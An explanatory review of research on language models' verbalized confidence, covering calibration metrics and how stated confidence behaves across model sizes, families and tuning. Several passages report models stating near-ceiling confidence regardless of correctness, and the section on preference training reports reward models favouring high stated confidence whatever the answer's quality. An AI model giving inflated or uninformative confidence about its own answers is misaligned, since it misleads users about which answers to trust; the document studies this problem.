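# Verbalized confidence and model size: when language models' stated confidence improves, and when it stays too high

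## What is verbalized confidence, and how is it judged?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to answer questions. Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states in its output text when asked how sure it is, either as a number, such as "95%", or as a phrase, such as "very likely". A wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one, so reliable stated confidence would help users decide which answers to accept and which to check. Several commercial systems also return only text, so stated confidence is one of the few signals outsiders can get. Researchers have to measure whether it is reliable, and whether it becomes more reliable as models grow from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to the largest systems of 2026.

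If a user asks a language model "Who was the third president of the United States?" and requests a best guess with a probability, the model may answer "Thomas Jefferson, 0.95". This is numeric confidence. If the prompt instead offers a list of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", the model may answer "Thomas Jefferson, almost certain". This is linguistic confidence, and so is a hedge in free text such as "I believe it was Jefferson". To score a phrase, researchers first convert it to a number, using a fixed scale or a survey of how people read the phrase.

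Token probability, a separate signal, is the probability that the model assigns to the text "Thomas Jefferson" itself. Researchers read it from the model's output distribution, not from its answer. It measures how expected a wording is, so a true claim with many possible paraphrases can get a low value while a fluent falsehood gets a high one. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" as an example of such a falsehood.

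### Where the idea comes from

Earlier work had relied on token probabilities, which reflect uncertainty about the wording of an answer as well as about its claim. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) therefore trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to follow its answer to an arithmetic problem with a statement such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". To their knowledge, nobody had shown calibrated statements of this kind before. Copying human doubt would not have been enough, because GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people at multiplying three small numbers. The training examples instead paired its answers with its own success rate on each type of problem.

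In the same year, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, compared models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. A model first proposed an answer. It then received the question again together with that answer and had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers took the probability of "(A)" as the model's self-assessment. This self-assessment improved with size in almost all cases. That is the cleanest early evidence on size, but it concerns a token probability, not a confidence that the models stated. The group also tried training models to reply with a percentage in steps of ten, saw no major gains in early experiments, and continued with a separate numerical output that they added to the model.

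### Calibration and its error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, if C is the confidence that comes with an answer, calibration requires that

P(answer is correct | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

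Nobody can check this at every value of c with a finite set of questions. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |acc − conf|, summed over all bins.

N is the total number of answers, n is the number in a given bin, acc is the share of that bin's answers that are right, and conf is the bin's average confidence. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration.

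Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question. All its answers fall in one bin, so the sum has a single term. If the model gets 60% of the questions right, its ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35. If it gets 90% right, its ECE is 0.05, which would look like good calibration in most comparisons, even though the model's stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

Most models spread their answers over several bins, so ECE depends on how the researcher draws them. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, as do Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, with ten bins, and Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, with twenty. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers into each of ten bins. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for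 Selective Prediction* (2026) covers both methods, with fifteen bins each. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), ECE also comes out too high when the bins hold few answers. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between studies that bin differently probably means little.

### Overconfidence and the lower bound on ECE

A model is overconfident when its average stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. A model that always gives 95% confidence is overconfident by 35 points if its accuracy is 60%, and by 5 points if its accuracy is 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

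The two quantities are nonetheless tied together. Without the absolute values, the weighted gaps of all bins add up to exactly the mean confidence minus the accuracy. Making each gap positive before adding can only raise the total, so

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|.

Shen proves this with the triangle inequality. ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction, because no bin's gap then cancels another's. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports such a case, for a model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing them out. Mean confidence was 0.553 and accuracy was 0.767. Every bin was underconfident, and ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins, whether of equal width or equal count. The comparison table that accompanied the model had seemed to show overconfidence.

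When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, their errors cancel in the average, so the mean gap understates the miscalibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) shows the same effect between groups of questions. Its pooled gap was only +0.027 because underconfident groups partly offset contributions as large as +0.057 from overconfident ones.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

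A user who wants to know which answers to check needs confidence that is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, whatever its average level. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

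The model that always gives 95% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 whether its accuracy is 60% or 90%, because every comparison is a tie. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all by the same amount doesn't change it, even if it greatly improves ECE.

Perfect calibration does not guarantee discrimination either. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. Yang and colleagues make this point about any constant score that equals the model's true accuracy. Real models can come close to this. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked to reason step by step on grade-school mathematics problems, stated 100% confidence in every answer. It was right 93.6% of the time, so its ECE was 0.064. In Shen's tests, Google's open model Gemma3-12B varied its stated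 confidence somewhat. It answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, close to chance.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports an "AUC" that is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. This AUC rises with the model's accuracy, and a value of 0.9 is not comparable with an AUROC of 0.9.

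### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = mean of (c − y)².

A lower Brier score is better. The score needs no bins, and it is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. ECE is not proper. A model that always says 95% has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95², or about 0.36, at 60% accuracy. Saying 50% every time would have been better, since that scores 0.25 at any accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the model that always says 95% scores about 0.09.

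Yang and colleagues set out a standard decomposition of the Brier score as a calibration term, minus a resolution term, plus an uncertainty term. Resolution measures how far actual accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the constant model, resolution is zero, so the score is 0.1225 + 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.0025 + 0.09 at 90%. More than half of the improvement comes from the uncertainty term, which depends on the model's accuracy and not on its stated confidence. A lower Brier score for a more accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its confidence has become more useful.

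The table adds two invented variants for comparison, both with 60% accuracy.

| What the model states | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% always | 60% | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 95% always | 90% | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 60% always | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 75% when wrong | 60% | +0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1.0 |

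The model in the last row is badly overconfident and has almost the same ECE as the model in the first row, but anyone who knew to distrust its 75% answers could catch every error. Its ECE is also higher than the lower bound, the mean gap, because the model is slightly underconfident when it is right and hugely overconfident when it is wrong.

### Why the studies of 2023 disagreed

By 2023, researchers were asking whether a model needs special training to state its confidence, or whether a user can simply ask for it. Tian and colleagues reported that asking works, while Xiong and colleagues reported that the stated confidence is too high and barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each group measured and what they compared it with. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the model's own token probabilities, which they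 estimated by drawing ten answers per question. They found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated, often with half the ECE, but it could still be poorly calibrated if the token probabilities were worse. Xiong and colleagues judged stated confidence against an absolute standard and also measured discrimination, where even GPT-4 averaged an AUROC of only 0.627.

The questions differed too. Tian and colleagues used short factual questions, while Xiong and colleagues also included arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and professional law. Even within the more favourable study, ChatGPT's ECE under the simplest one-step prompt rose from 0.068 on trivia to 0.389 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Prompt wording explains another part of the difference. Yang and colleagues tested both groups' basic prompts on the same models and questions, and Tian and colleagues' prompt produced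 better-calibrated confidence scores, especially from large models.

### What "larger" can mean

The most literal meaning of model size is parameter count. Comparing parameter counts isolates the effect of size only within one family, meaning models that one developer built with the same design and training recipe. Across families, the comparison can be very misleading. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had an average ECE of 0.52, while Vicuna, with 13 billion, had 0.46. This doesn't show that more parameters worsen calibration, since the two models come from different developers and were trained differently. Xiong and colleagues also write that calibration improves as model capacity scales, but they order the models GPT-3, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, which is a ranking by capability.

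The four models of Kadavath and colleagues come closest to a controlled series because they share an architecture and training setup, but their confidence was measured from token probabilities. For verbalized confidence, Shen's eleven open models approximate such a series well. They are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion, and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The Llama series is the least controlled of the three because its two smaller models are from release 3.2 and its largest is from release 3.1.

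The parameter counts of many commercial models are secret, so "larger" means a bigger tier in one developer's range, such as GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini. Yang and colleagues list parameter counts for eight open models and question marks for three from OpenAI, but they place all three, including GPT-4o mini, in their "large" group. Tiers show which model is larger but not by how much, and models in different tiers may also differ in training.

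People also call later generations of a model larger, as with GPT-4 after GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 after Claude 1. Tian and colleagues found that Claude 2 was clearly better than Claude 1 at stating its confidence, but noted that the lack of published technical details limits any explanation. A new generation can also bring new data and training methods, so an improvement is evidence of the developer's progress but little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

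Even in a clean family, the larger models usually answer more questions correctly, which confounds comparisons across sizes. Higher accuracy alone can lower both ECE and the Brier score, as the example of the model that always says 95% shows. Concluding that a larger model is better at recognizing its own errors therefore requires comparing accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC together.

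## Can small or untuned models state a usable confidence at all?

Early tests of verbalized confidence mostly used large commercial chat models, which can give the impression that only large models that follow instructions well can state useful confidence. Tian and colleagues contributed to this impression. They found that stated confidence often beats token probabilities, but limited that claim to "large RLHF-LMs". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a training stage that uses people's ratings to steer a model towards the replies they prefer.

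Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. Only the Llama model had a public parameter count, and its stated confidence improved on token probabilities much less consistently than that of the GPT models and Claude 2. The group tested no small models and no base models (models that have only learned to predict text), so their results leave open whether small or untuned models can do the same.

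A model can fail to state a usable confidence by not returning an answer and a number in a readable form, by repeating a number from the prompt, or by giving a number that is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A more tolerant parser can often recover unreadable replies, and removing example scores from the prompt leaves the model nothing to copy. The third failure is harder to fix, because rescaling the numbers afterward can't make them separate right answers from wrong ones.

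### Replies that break the format

Shen tested eleven models, all small enough to run on a laptop and all instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Each model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, a comma and a whole-number confidence. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen set aside 200 questions from each set for calibration and tested the models on the remaining 1,271 ARC and 617 TruthfulQA questions.

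Before the test, Shen noticed that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a weak model that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same model would have scored 24.8%.

A strict program read each reply, and a more tolerant one then tried to read those that failed. Ten of the eleven models kept to the exact format in more than 96% of replies. Llama 3.2 1B did so in only 27.7%, but the two programs together could read a confidence in 71.6% of its replies. Size does not explain this failure, since Qwen2.5 0.5B has half as many parameters and followed the format almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues also left the Falcon and Mistral families out of their benchmark because the researchers had trouble getting replies in the right format, and both families include models far larger than 1 billion parameters.

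An awkward prompt can cause the same kind of failure in models that otherwise avoid it. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for an answer followed by a percentage. The other told the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning or explanation. Five models answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly with the percentage prompt but fewer than 5% with the ten-step prompt, probably because they chose a class without answering the question. At least 96% of their replies to the ten-step prompt were readable. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 65.2% correctly with that prompt, but only 30.7% of its replies were readable. Cacioli blames this particular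 prompt and does not conclude that small models cannot use verbal scales.

### Numbers copied from the prompt

Some prompts in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues include example questions with answers and confidence scores. One prompt has a single example, scored 47%. Another has five, scored 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%, which the group chose to cover the whole range and avoid favouring high or low values. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B often returned one of these scores. The group deleted every reply that repeated an example score, which left comparatively few from this model for the prompts with examples.

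A model that copies the example scores can easily seem cautious. If it repeated the five scores at random, its average confidence would be 49% with a wide spread, so it would look much less overconfident than a model that always says 95%, even though its scores would be unrelated to the questions.

Even after the copies were deleted, Gemma 1.1 2B's accuracy was nearly the same whatever confidence it stated, and Yang and colleagues excluded it from the rest of their analysis. The examples in the prompt caused the copying but not this second problem.

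### Proper numbers that carry no information

In Shen's test, the four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs close to chance, between 0.477 and 0.531. Three of the four followed the format almost perfectly, so a model can follow the format without its stated confidence being informative.

Low accuracy is enough to explain some of these results. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, about what guessing among four options gives. A model that guesses every answer, and knows it, would state 25% confidence every time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. But Gemma 3 1B's stated confidence was too high. Its ECE was 0.687, which at that accuracy is only possible if it stated very high confidence in answers that were no better than guesses.

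Qwen2.5 1.5B is a clearer case of a missing signal. It answered 66.5% of the ARC questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.492, which is about chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Models several times larger can have almost the same problem. Under the percentage prompt in Cacioli's test, the seven models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of readable replies on average. The share ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% and was above 87% for six of the seven. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 replies each.

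Cacioli screened these replies with a test adapted from the checks psychologists use to find uninterpretable answer sheets in clinical personality tests. The screen divides confidence at 50% and rejects a model if more than 95% of its replies fall on one side, or if it gives high confidence to nearly all its wrong answers. All seven models failed. The screen is harsh because it treats 60% and 100% confidence as the same. AUROC, which does account for such differences, ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

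The higher of those values suggests that the stated confidence still carries some information. But when about nine in ten answers share nearly the same confidence, the ordering depends on the few that do not. A user could treat those few as doubtful but would learn little about which of the others to check.

The models may contain more information about their errors than they state. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, examined Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 other trivia questions. Its stated confidence was at the ceiling in 97.7% of replies and had an AUROC of 0.554. Two other signals from the same model did much better:

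- The entropy of its first output token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first pieces of text, had an AUROC of 0.701.
- A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, reached up to 0.837.

The probe learned from answers that the researcher had marked as right or wrong, so its score reflects what an outside program can extract, not what the model could report unaided. Still, the score suggests that a 4-billion-parameter model has some information about whether its answers are right, even when its stated confidence is uninformative. Fine-tuning can bring some of that information into the stated number.

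### The Qwen3 series

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, on subjects from physics to law. In a single prompt, they asked for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure.

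The best evidence on size comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had similar training. The table gives the numeric confidence results for the base and instruction-tuned versions.

| Parameters | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | AUROC, base | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.5% | 24.8% | 0.711 | 0.663 | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| 1.7 billion | 37.4% | 39.9% | 0.539 | 0.499 | 0.538 | 0.584 |
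| 4 billion | 52.6% | 52.9% | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.643 | 0.691 |
| 8 billion | 55.6% | 58.7% | 0.359 | 0.320 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
| 14 billion | 59.3% | 63.2% | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.624 | 0.704 |
| 32 billion | – | 69.7% | – | 0.228 | – | 0.689 |

Among the tuned models, the smallest has an AUROC close to chance, and the 1.7-billion model is only a little better. The largest jump in AUROC comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Tao and colleagues write that the 14- and 32-billion models consistently beat the smaller ones on both calibration and discrimination. Their results for numeric confidence support this for calibration, since ECE keeps falling as accuracy rises, but not for discrimination, where the 8-billion model has the highest AUROC. Its AUROC of 0.712 equals that of Llama 3.1 405B, which is about fifty times larger. The Llama model was more accurate, at 72.2%, and had about half the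 ECE.

These figures only cover replies that the researchers' program could read. It dropped an average of 17% of replies per model, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3 0.6B. To test the effect of missing replies, the researchers randomly sampled replies from a much stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, and found that half of the questions gave nearly the same ECE and AUROC as the full set. This doesn't settle the matter, because replies that break the format are not a random sample. In Cacioli's test, for example, 18.8% of correct replies were unreadable, compared with 10.1% of incorrect ones. The results for the smallest Qwen3 models are therefore less certain than reporting them to three decimal places implies.

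A small model's failure to follow instructions can look like good self-assessment. Tao and colleagues also had a separate language model judge how confident each reply sounded, with the stated number removed. By this measure, Qwen3 0.6B had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than the 0.705 of the 32-billion-parameter model. They found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of doubt. The judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. For the smallest model, failure to follow instructions seems to have been a better sign of error than the confidence it stated.

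### Base models against instruction-tuned models

The Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters stated a usable confidence without instruction tuning. They reached AUROCs of 0.643 and 0.660, well above the tuned 1.7-billion model. Tuning still helped at every size with both a base and a tuned version, raising AUROC by 0.025 to 0.080. The 4-billion pair gives the cleanest comparison because the two versions were almost equally accurate. Higher accuracy therefore cannot explain why tuning lowered ECE from 0.403 to 0.370 and raised AUROC from 0.643 to 0.691.

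An untuned model needs a prompt that asks for its confidence. Cacioli gave the base version of Llama 3 8B only a question and "A:" to continue from, and the model stated no confidence. Tao and colleagues instead spelled out the full reply format for every model. Base models may follow that format less reliably, in which case their figures describe a more selective group of replies.

Larger base models do not always state a usable confidence either. In tests by Tao and colleagues, the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.552, close to that of the Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion.

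### What preference training does

Developers usually tune a model in two stages, first training it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then training it to produce replies that people prefer. Tao and colleagues compared base models with models that had been through both stages, so their results do not separate the effects of each stage.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied only the second stage. It compared two models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, with versions that had also had preference training. One version was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which rewards replies using scores from a separate reward model, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies. Each model answered common-sense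 questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models without preference training used a wide range of scores, while those with it mostly gave scores near the top.

To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested the reward signal. They made two copies of a reply and added a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward model consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher confidence, whether the reply was good or bad. The DPO model, tested the same way, did too. A model trained to maximize such a reward will learn to state high confidence whether or not it is right. Reward models' training data usually contain few requests for a confidence score, so this preference is probably a side effect and not something the raters asked for.

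They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary PPO and tested them on six question sets. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, PPO generally raised accuracy but also raised ECE and lowered AUROC. Higher accuracy would normally have lowered ECE, so the increase is strong evidence that PPO harmed calibration. When they changed the reward to favour high confidence only on better replies, calibration improved again without a loss of accuracy.

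These results are compatible with those for Qwen3. Supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to understand the request and use the scale, and preference training may then undo part of the gain. The net effect would depend on how the developer trained the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence to particular components inside two 3-billion-parameter models. They cite Leng and colleagues' result and suggest comparing the pretrained, supervised and preference-trained versions of one model as a next step. Making this comparison at several sizes would show whether preference training harms small models more than large ones.

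### Where the floor lies

Three of the models appear in several of these tests, so we can see how much a single model's AUROC depends on the prompt and the questions.

| Model | Shen, ARC-Challenge | Shen, TruthfulQA | Tao and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | Cacioli, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.554 | 0.537 | 0.596 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 0.519 | 0.599 | 0.683 |

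Llama 3.1 8B ranges from 0.519 to 0.683. That spread is as large as the difference between Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B under a single prompt, so test conditions can matter as much for a model of this size as a sevenfold increase in parameters. The effects of the prompt and the questions can't be separated here, because both change between studies. Tao and colleagues' figures are higher than Shen's for all three models, possibly because they asked for a short analysis. Shen and Cacioli ran compressed versions of the models to save memory, but this probably matters little, since compression generally changed the results for Qwen3 by less than 5% in Tao and colleagues' tests.

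Differences between families are also large. With the same prompt and questions, Tao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.495 for the first version of Mistral 7B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen3 4B, which is smaller and more recent, reached 0.691. A minimum size based on parameter count alone would exclude Qwen3 4B before the two larger models that scored worse.

Results are consistently poor below about 2 billion parameters. Neither Shen nor Tao and colleagues got a numeric confidence much better than chance from any tuned model of that size that answered without long reasoning, and Yang and colleagues got the same result with a 2-billion-parameter model. Long reasoning can help some models this small. In Qwen3's reasoning mode, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 0.686, though the 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.519. Size therefore seems to limit the smallest models, partly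 because they get so few answers right.

Whether a model with 3 to 9 billion parameters can state a usable confidence depends on its family, its tuning and the prompt. In the best models of this size, stated confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as it does in some far larger ones, while others give almost the same number every time. Instruction tuning usually helps but isn't essential, and preference training can make the stated confidence worse.

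Anyone using such a model has to test it with the prompt and the kind of questions it will face. This need not take many questions. When Cacioli randomly split the 524 trivia questions into two halves, the screen's result was the same on both halves for every tuned model under each prompt.

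## Does stated confidence become better calibrated as models grow, and why?

Nearly every comparison of stated confidence across model sizes has found that expected calibration error (ECE) falls as models grow. Most of that fall occurs because larger models are right more often, while the confidence they state stays about as high as that of small models. Tao and colleagues, who also found that larger language models were better calibrated, contrast their results with the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, which they cite for the view that larger neural networks are more overconfident.

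### The first comparisons

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues asked five models to answer questions from eight datasets and state their confidence. Two datasets tested common sense, two tested arithmetic, two contained puzzles about dates and counting objects, and two covered professional law and business ethics. The table follows the researchers in ordering the models by capability, not parameter count.

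| Model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on a single set | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.323 to 0.827 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.170 to 0.760 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.262 to 0.718 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.224 to 0.660 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.085 to 0.310 | 0.627 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, ECE fell by about two thirds, but AUROC rose by only 11 points. The paper reports this rise as a 22.2% improvement, relative to GPT-3's score. Much of it came from one set of grade-school mathematics problems, on which GPT-4 reached an AUROC of 0.81. GPT-4 averaged 0.60 over the other seven sets and scored 0.52, close to chance, on counting objects.

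In the same study, the area under a precision-recall curve for finding wrong answers seems to get worse with capability, falling from 0.547 for GPT-3 to 0.342 for GPT-4. A model with random confidences gets an area equal to its share of wrong answers, so a model that makes fewer mistakes starts from a lower baseline. The matching area for finding right answers rose from 0.469 to 0.784, largely because its baseline rises with accuracy. Readers can't tell much about self-assessment from either figure without also knowing the model's accuracy.

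Xiong and colleagues suspected that larger models were better calibrated mostly because they were more accurate. They had seen a similar effect within a single model. When they asked GPT-3.5 to reason step by step on the mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 28% to 80.3% and its ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

A year later, Yang and colleagues ran a broader test with eleven models, ten question sets and seventeen prompts. They drew 1,000 replies at random for each combination, so that large question sets would not dominate, and averaged each model's results over all the prompts, so that a single unlucky wording could not determine a model's result. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they account only for the random choice of questions, not for how a model's replies might change if it were asked again.

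Yang and colleagues found overconfidence at every size. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, expected calibration error (ECE) was around 0.1. Only three of the models have a published parameter count that high: Llama 3 70B and two Qwen1.5 models with 72 and 110 billion. The average confidence of some families dropped beyond a certain size, but Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in calibration to higher accuracy. Their results by question set are consistent with this, since stated confidence stayed high while average accuracy ranged from about 50% on the hardest set to 90% on the easiest.

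### How accuracy closes the gap

Shen's size series shows most clearly why calibration improves with scale. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Shen concludes that larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy rises toward a fixed confidence level, and that they do not hedge more.

Shen gives medians, but the published figures also set an upper limit on mean confidence. ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if every bin is overconfident. The table applies this limit to Google's Gemma 3 models on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge.

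| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.942 | 0.516 |
| 4 billion | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.950 | 0.544 |
| 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.960 | 0.509 |

The largest model's ECE is a tenth of the smallest's, but this improvement comes from higher accuracy rather than better self-assessment. The highest possible mean confidence rose only from 0.94 to 0.96, and AUROC stayed near chance. A typical answer from either model comes with a confidence of around 95%, but the smallest model is right about one time in four and the largest about nine times in ten.

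For a model that is overconfident in every bin, the change in ECE between a small and a large version splits exactly into two parts:

fall in ECE = rise in accuracy + fall in mean confidence.

For Gemma 3 on ARC, ECE fell by 0.619 from the smaller model to the larger one, while accuracy rose by 0.637. The rise in accuracy therefore accounts for the entire improvement in calibration. The difference of −0.018 suggests that the larger model, if anything, stated slightly higher confidence.

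On the same questions, the AUROC of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.522 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.655 at 14 billion, with most of the increase at 7 and 14 billion. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Gemma. The largest model in each family made over 100 errors on the 1,271 test questions, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.03. Qwen2.5 14B is about five standard errors above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and Gemma 3 12B is within one. Growth can therefore improve a model's ability to separate right from wrong answers, but it did so in only one of these two families.

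Even Qwen2.5 did not become less confident overall as model size increased. The sum of its accuracy and ECE, which is an upper limit on its mean confidence, rose from 0.834 to 0.941. This does not prove that mean confidence rose, but it rules out a general drop in confidence as the reason ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023.

The next table shows the same split for every family that Shen tested and for four that Tao and colleagues tested on the harder MMLU-Pro questions. Each row compares the smallest and largest models of a family. A positive number in the "limit" column means the highest possible mean confidence rose with size.

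| Family and sizes (billions) | Questions | Rise in accuracy | Fall in ECE | Change in limit on mean confidence | AUROC, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 | ARC | 0.637 | 0.619 | +0.018 | 0.516 to 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 | ARC | 0.581 | 0.474 | +0.107 | 0.522 to 0.655 |
| Llama, 1 to 8 | ARC | 0.494 | 0.382 | +0.112 | 0.531 to 0.538 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 | TruthfulQA | 0.434 | 0.413 | +0.021 | 0.489 to 0.640 |
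| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 | TruthfulQA | 0.561 | 0.502 | +0.059 | 0.477 to 0.629 |
| Llama, 1 to 8 | TruthfulQA | 0.259 | 0.138 | +0.121 | 0.503 to 0.519 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 32 | MMLU-Pro | 0.449 | 0.435 | +0.014 | 0.526 to 0.689 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 27 | MMLU-Pro | 0.492 | 0.548 | −0.056 | 0.513 to 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 to 32 | MMLU-Pro | 0.267 | 0.303 | −0.036 | 0.596 to 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 | MMLU-Pro | 0.273 | 0.196 | +0.077 | 0.599 to 0.712 |

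The limit rose in eight of the ten rows and fell by less than 0.06 in the other two. The rows for the small Llama models are the least exact, because the 1-billion-parameter model often gave no readable confidence and Shen's accuracy figure includes some answers that the ECE figure leaves out. The Llama 3.1 row has neither problem and covers a fiftyfold increase in parameters. Accuracy rose by 27 points in that row, but ECE fell by only 20, most likely because the larger model also stated higher confidence.

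### Harder questions bring the gap back

If ECE falls because accuracy approaches a fixed level of stated confidence, it should rise again when the same model answers harder questions. Shen's two question sets can be used to check this, because every model scored lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC.

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, ARC | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 41.2% | 0.224 | 0.541 |
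| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 50.7% | 0.164 | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 69.2% | 0.043 | 0.211 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 67.1% | 0.068 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 78.5% | 0.023 | 0.129 |

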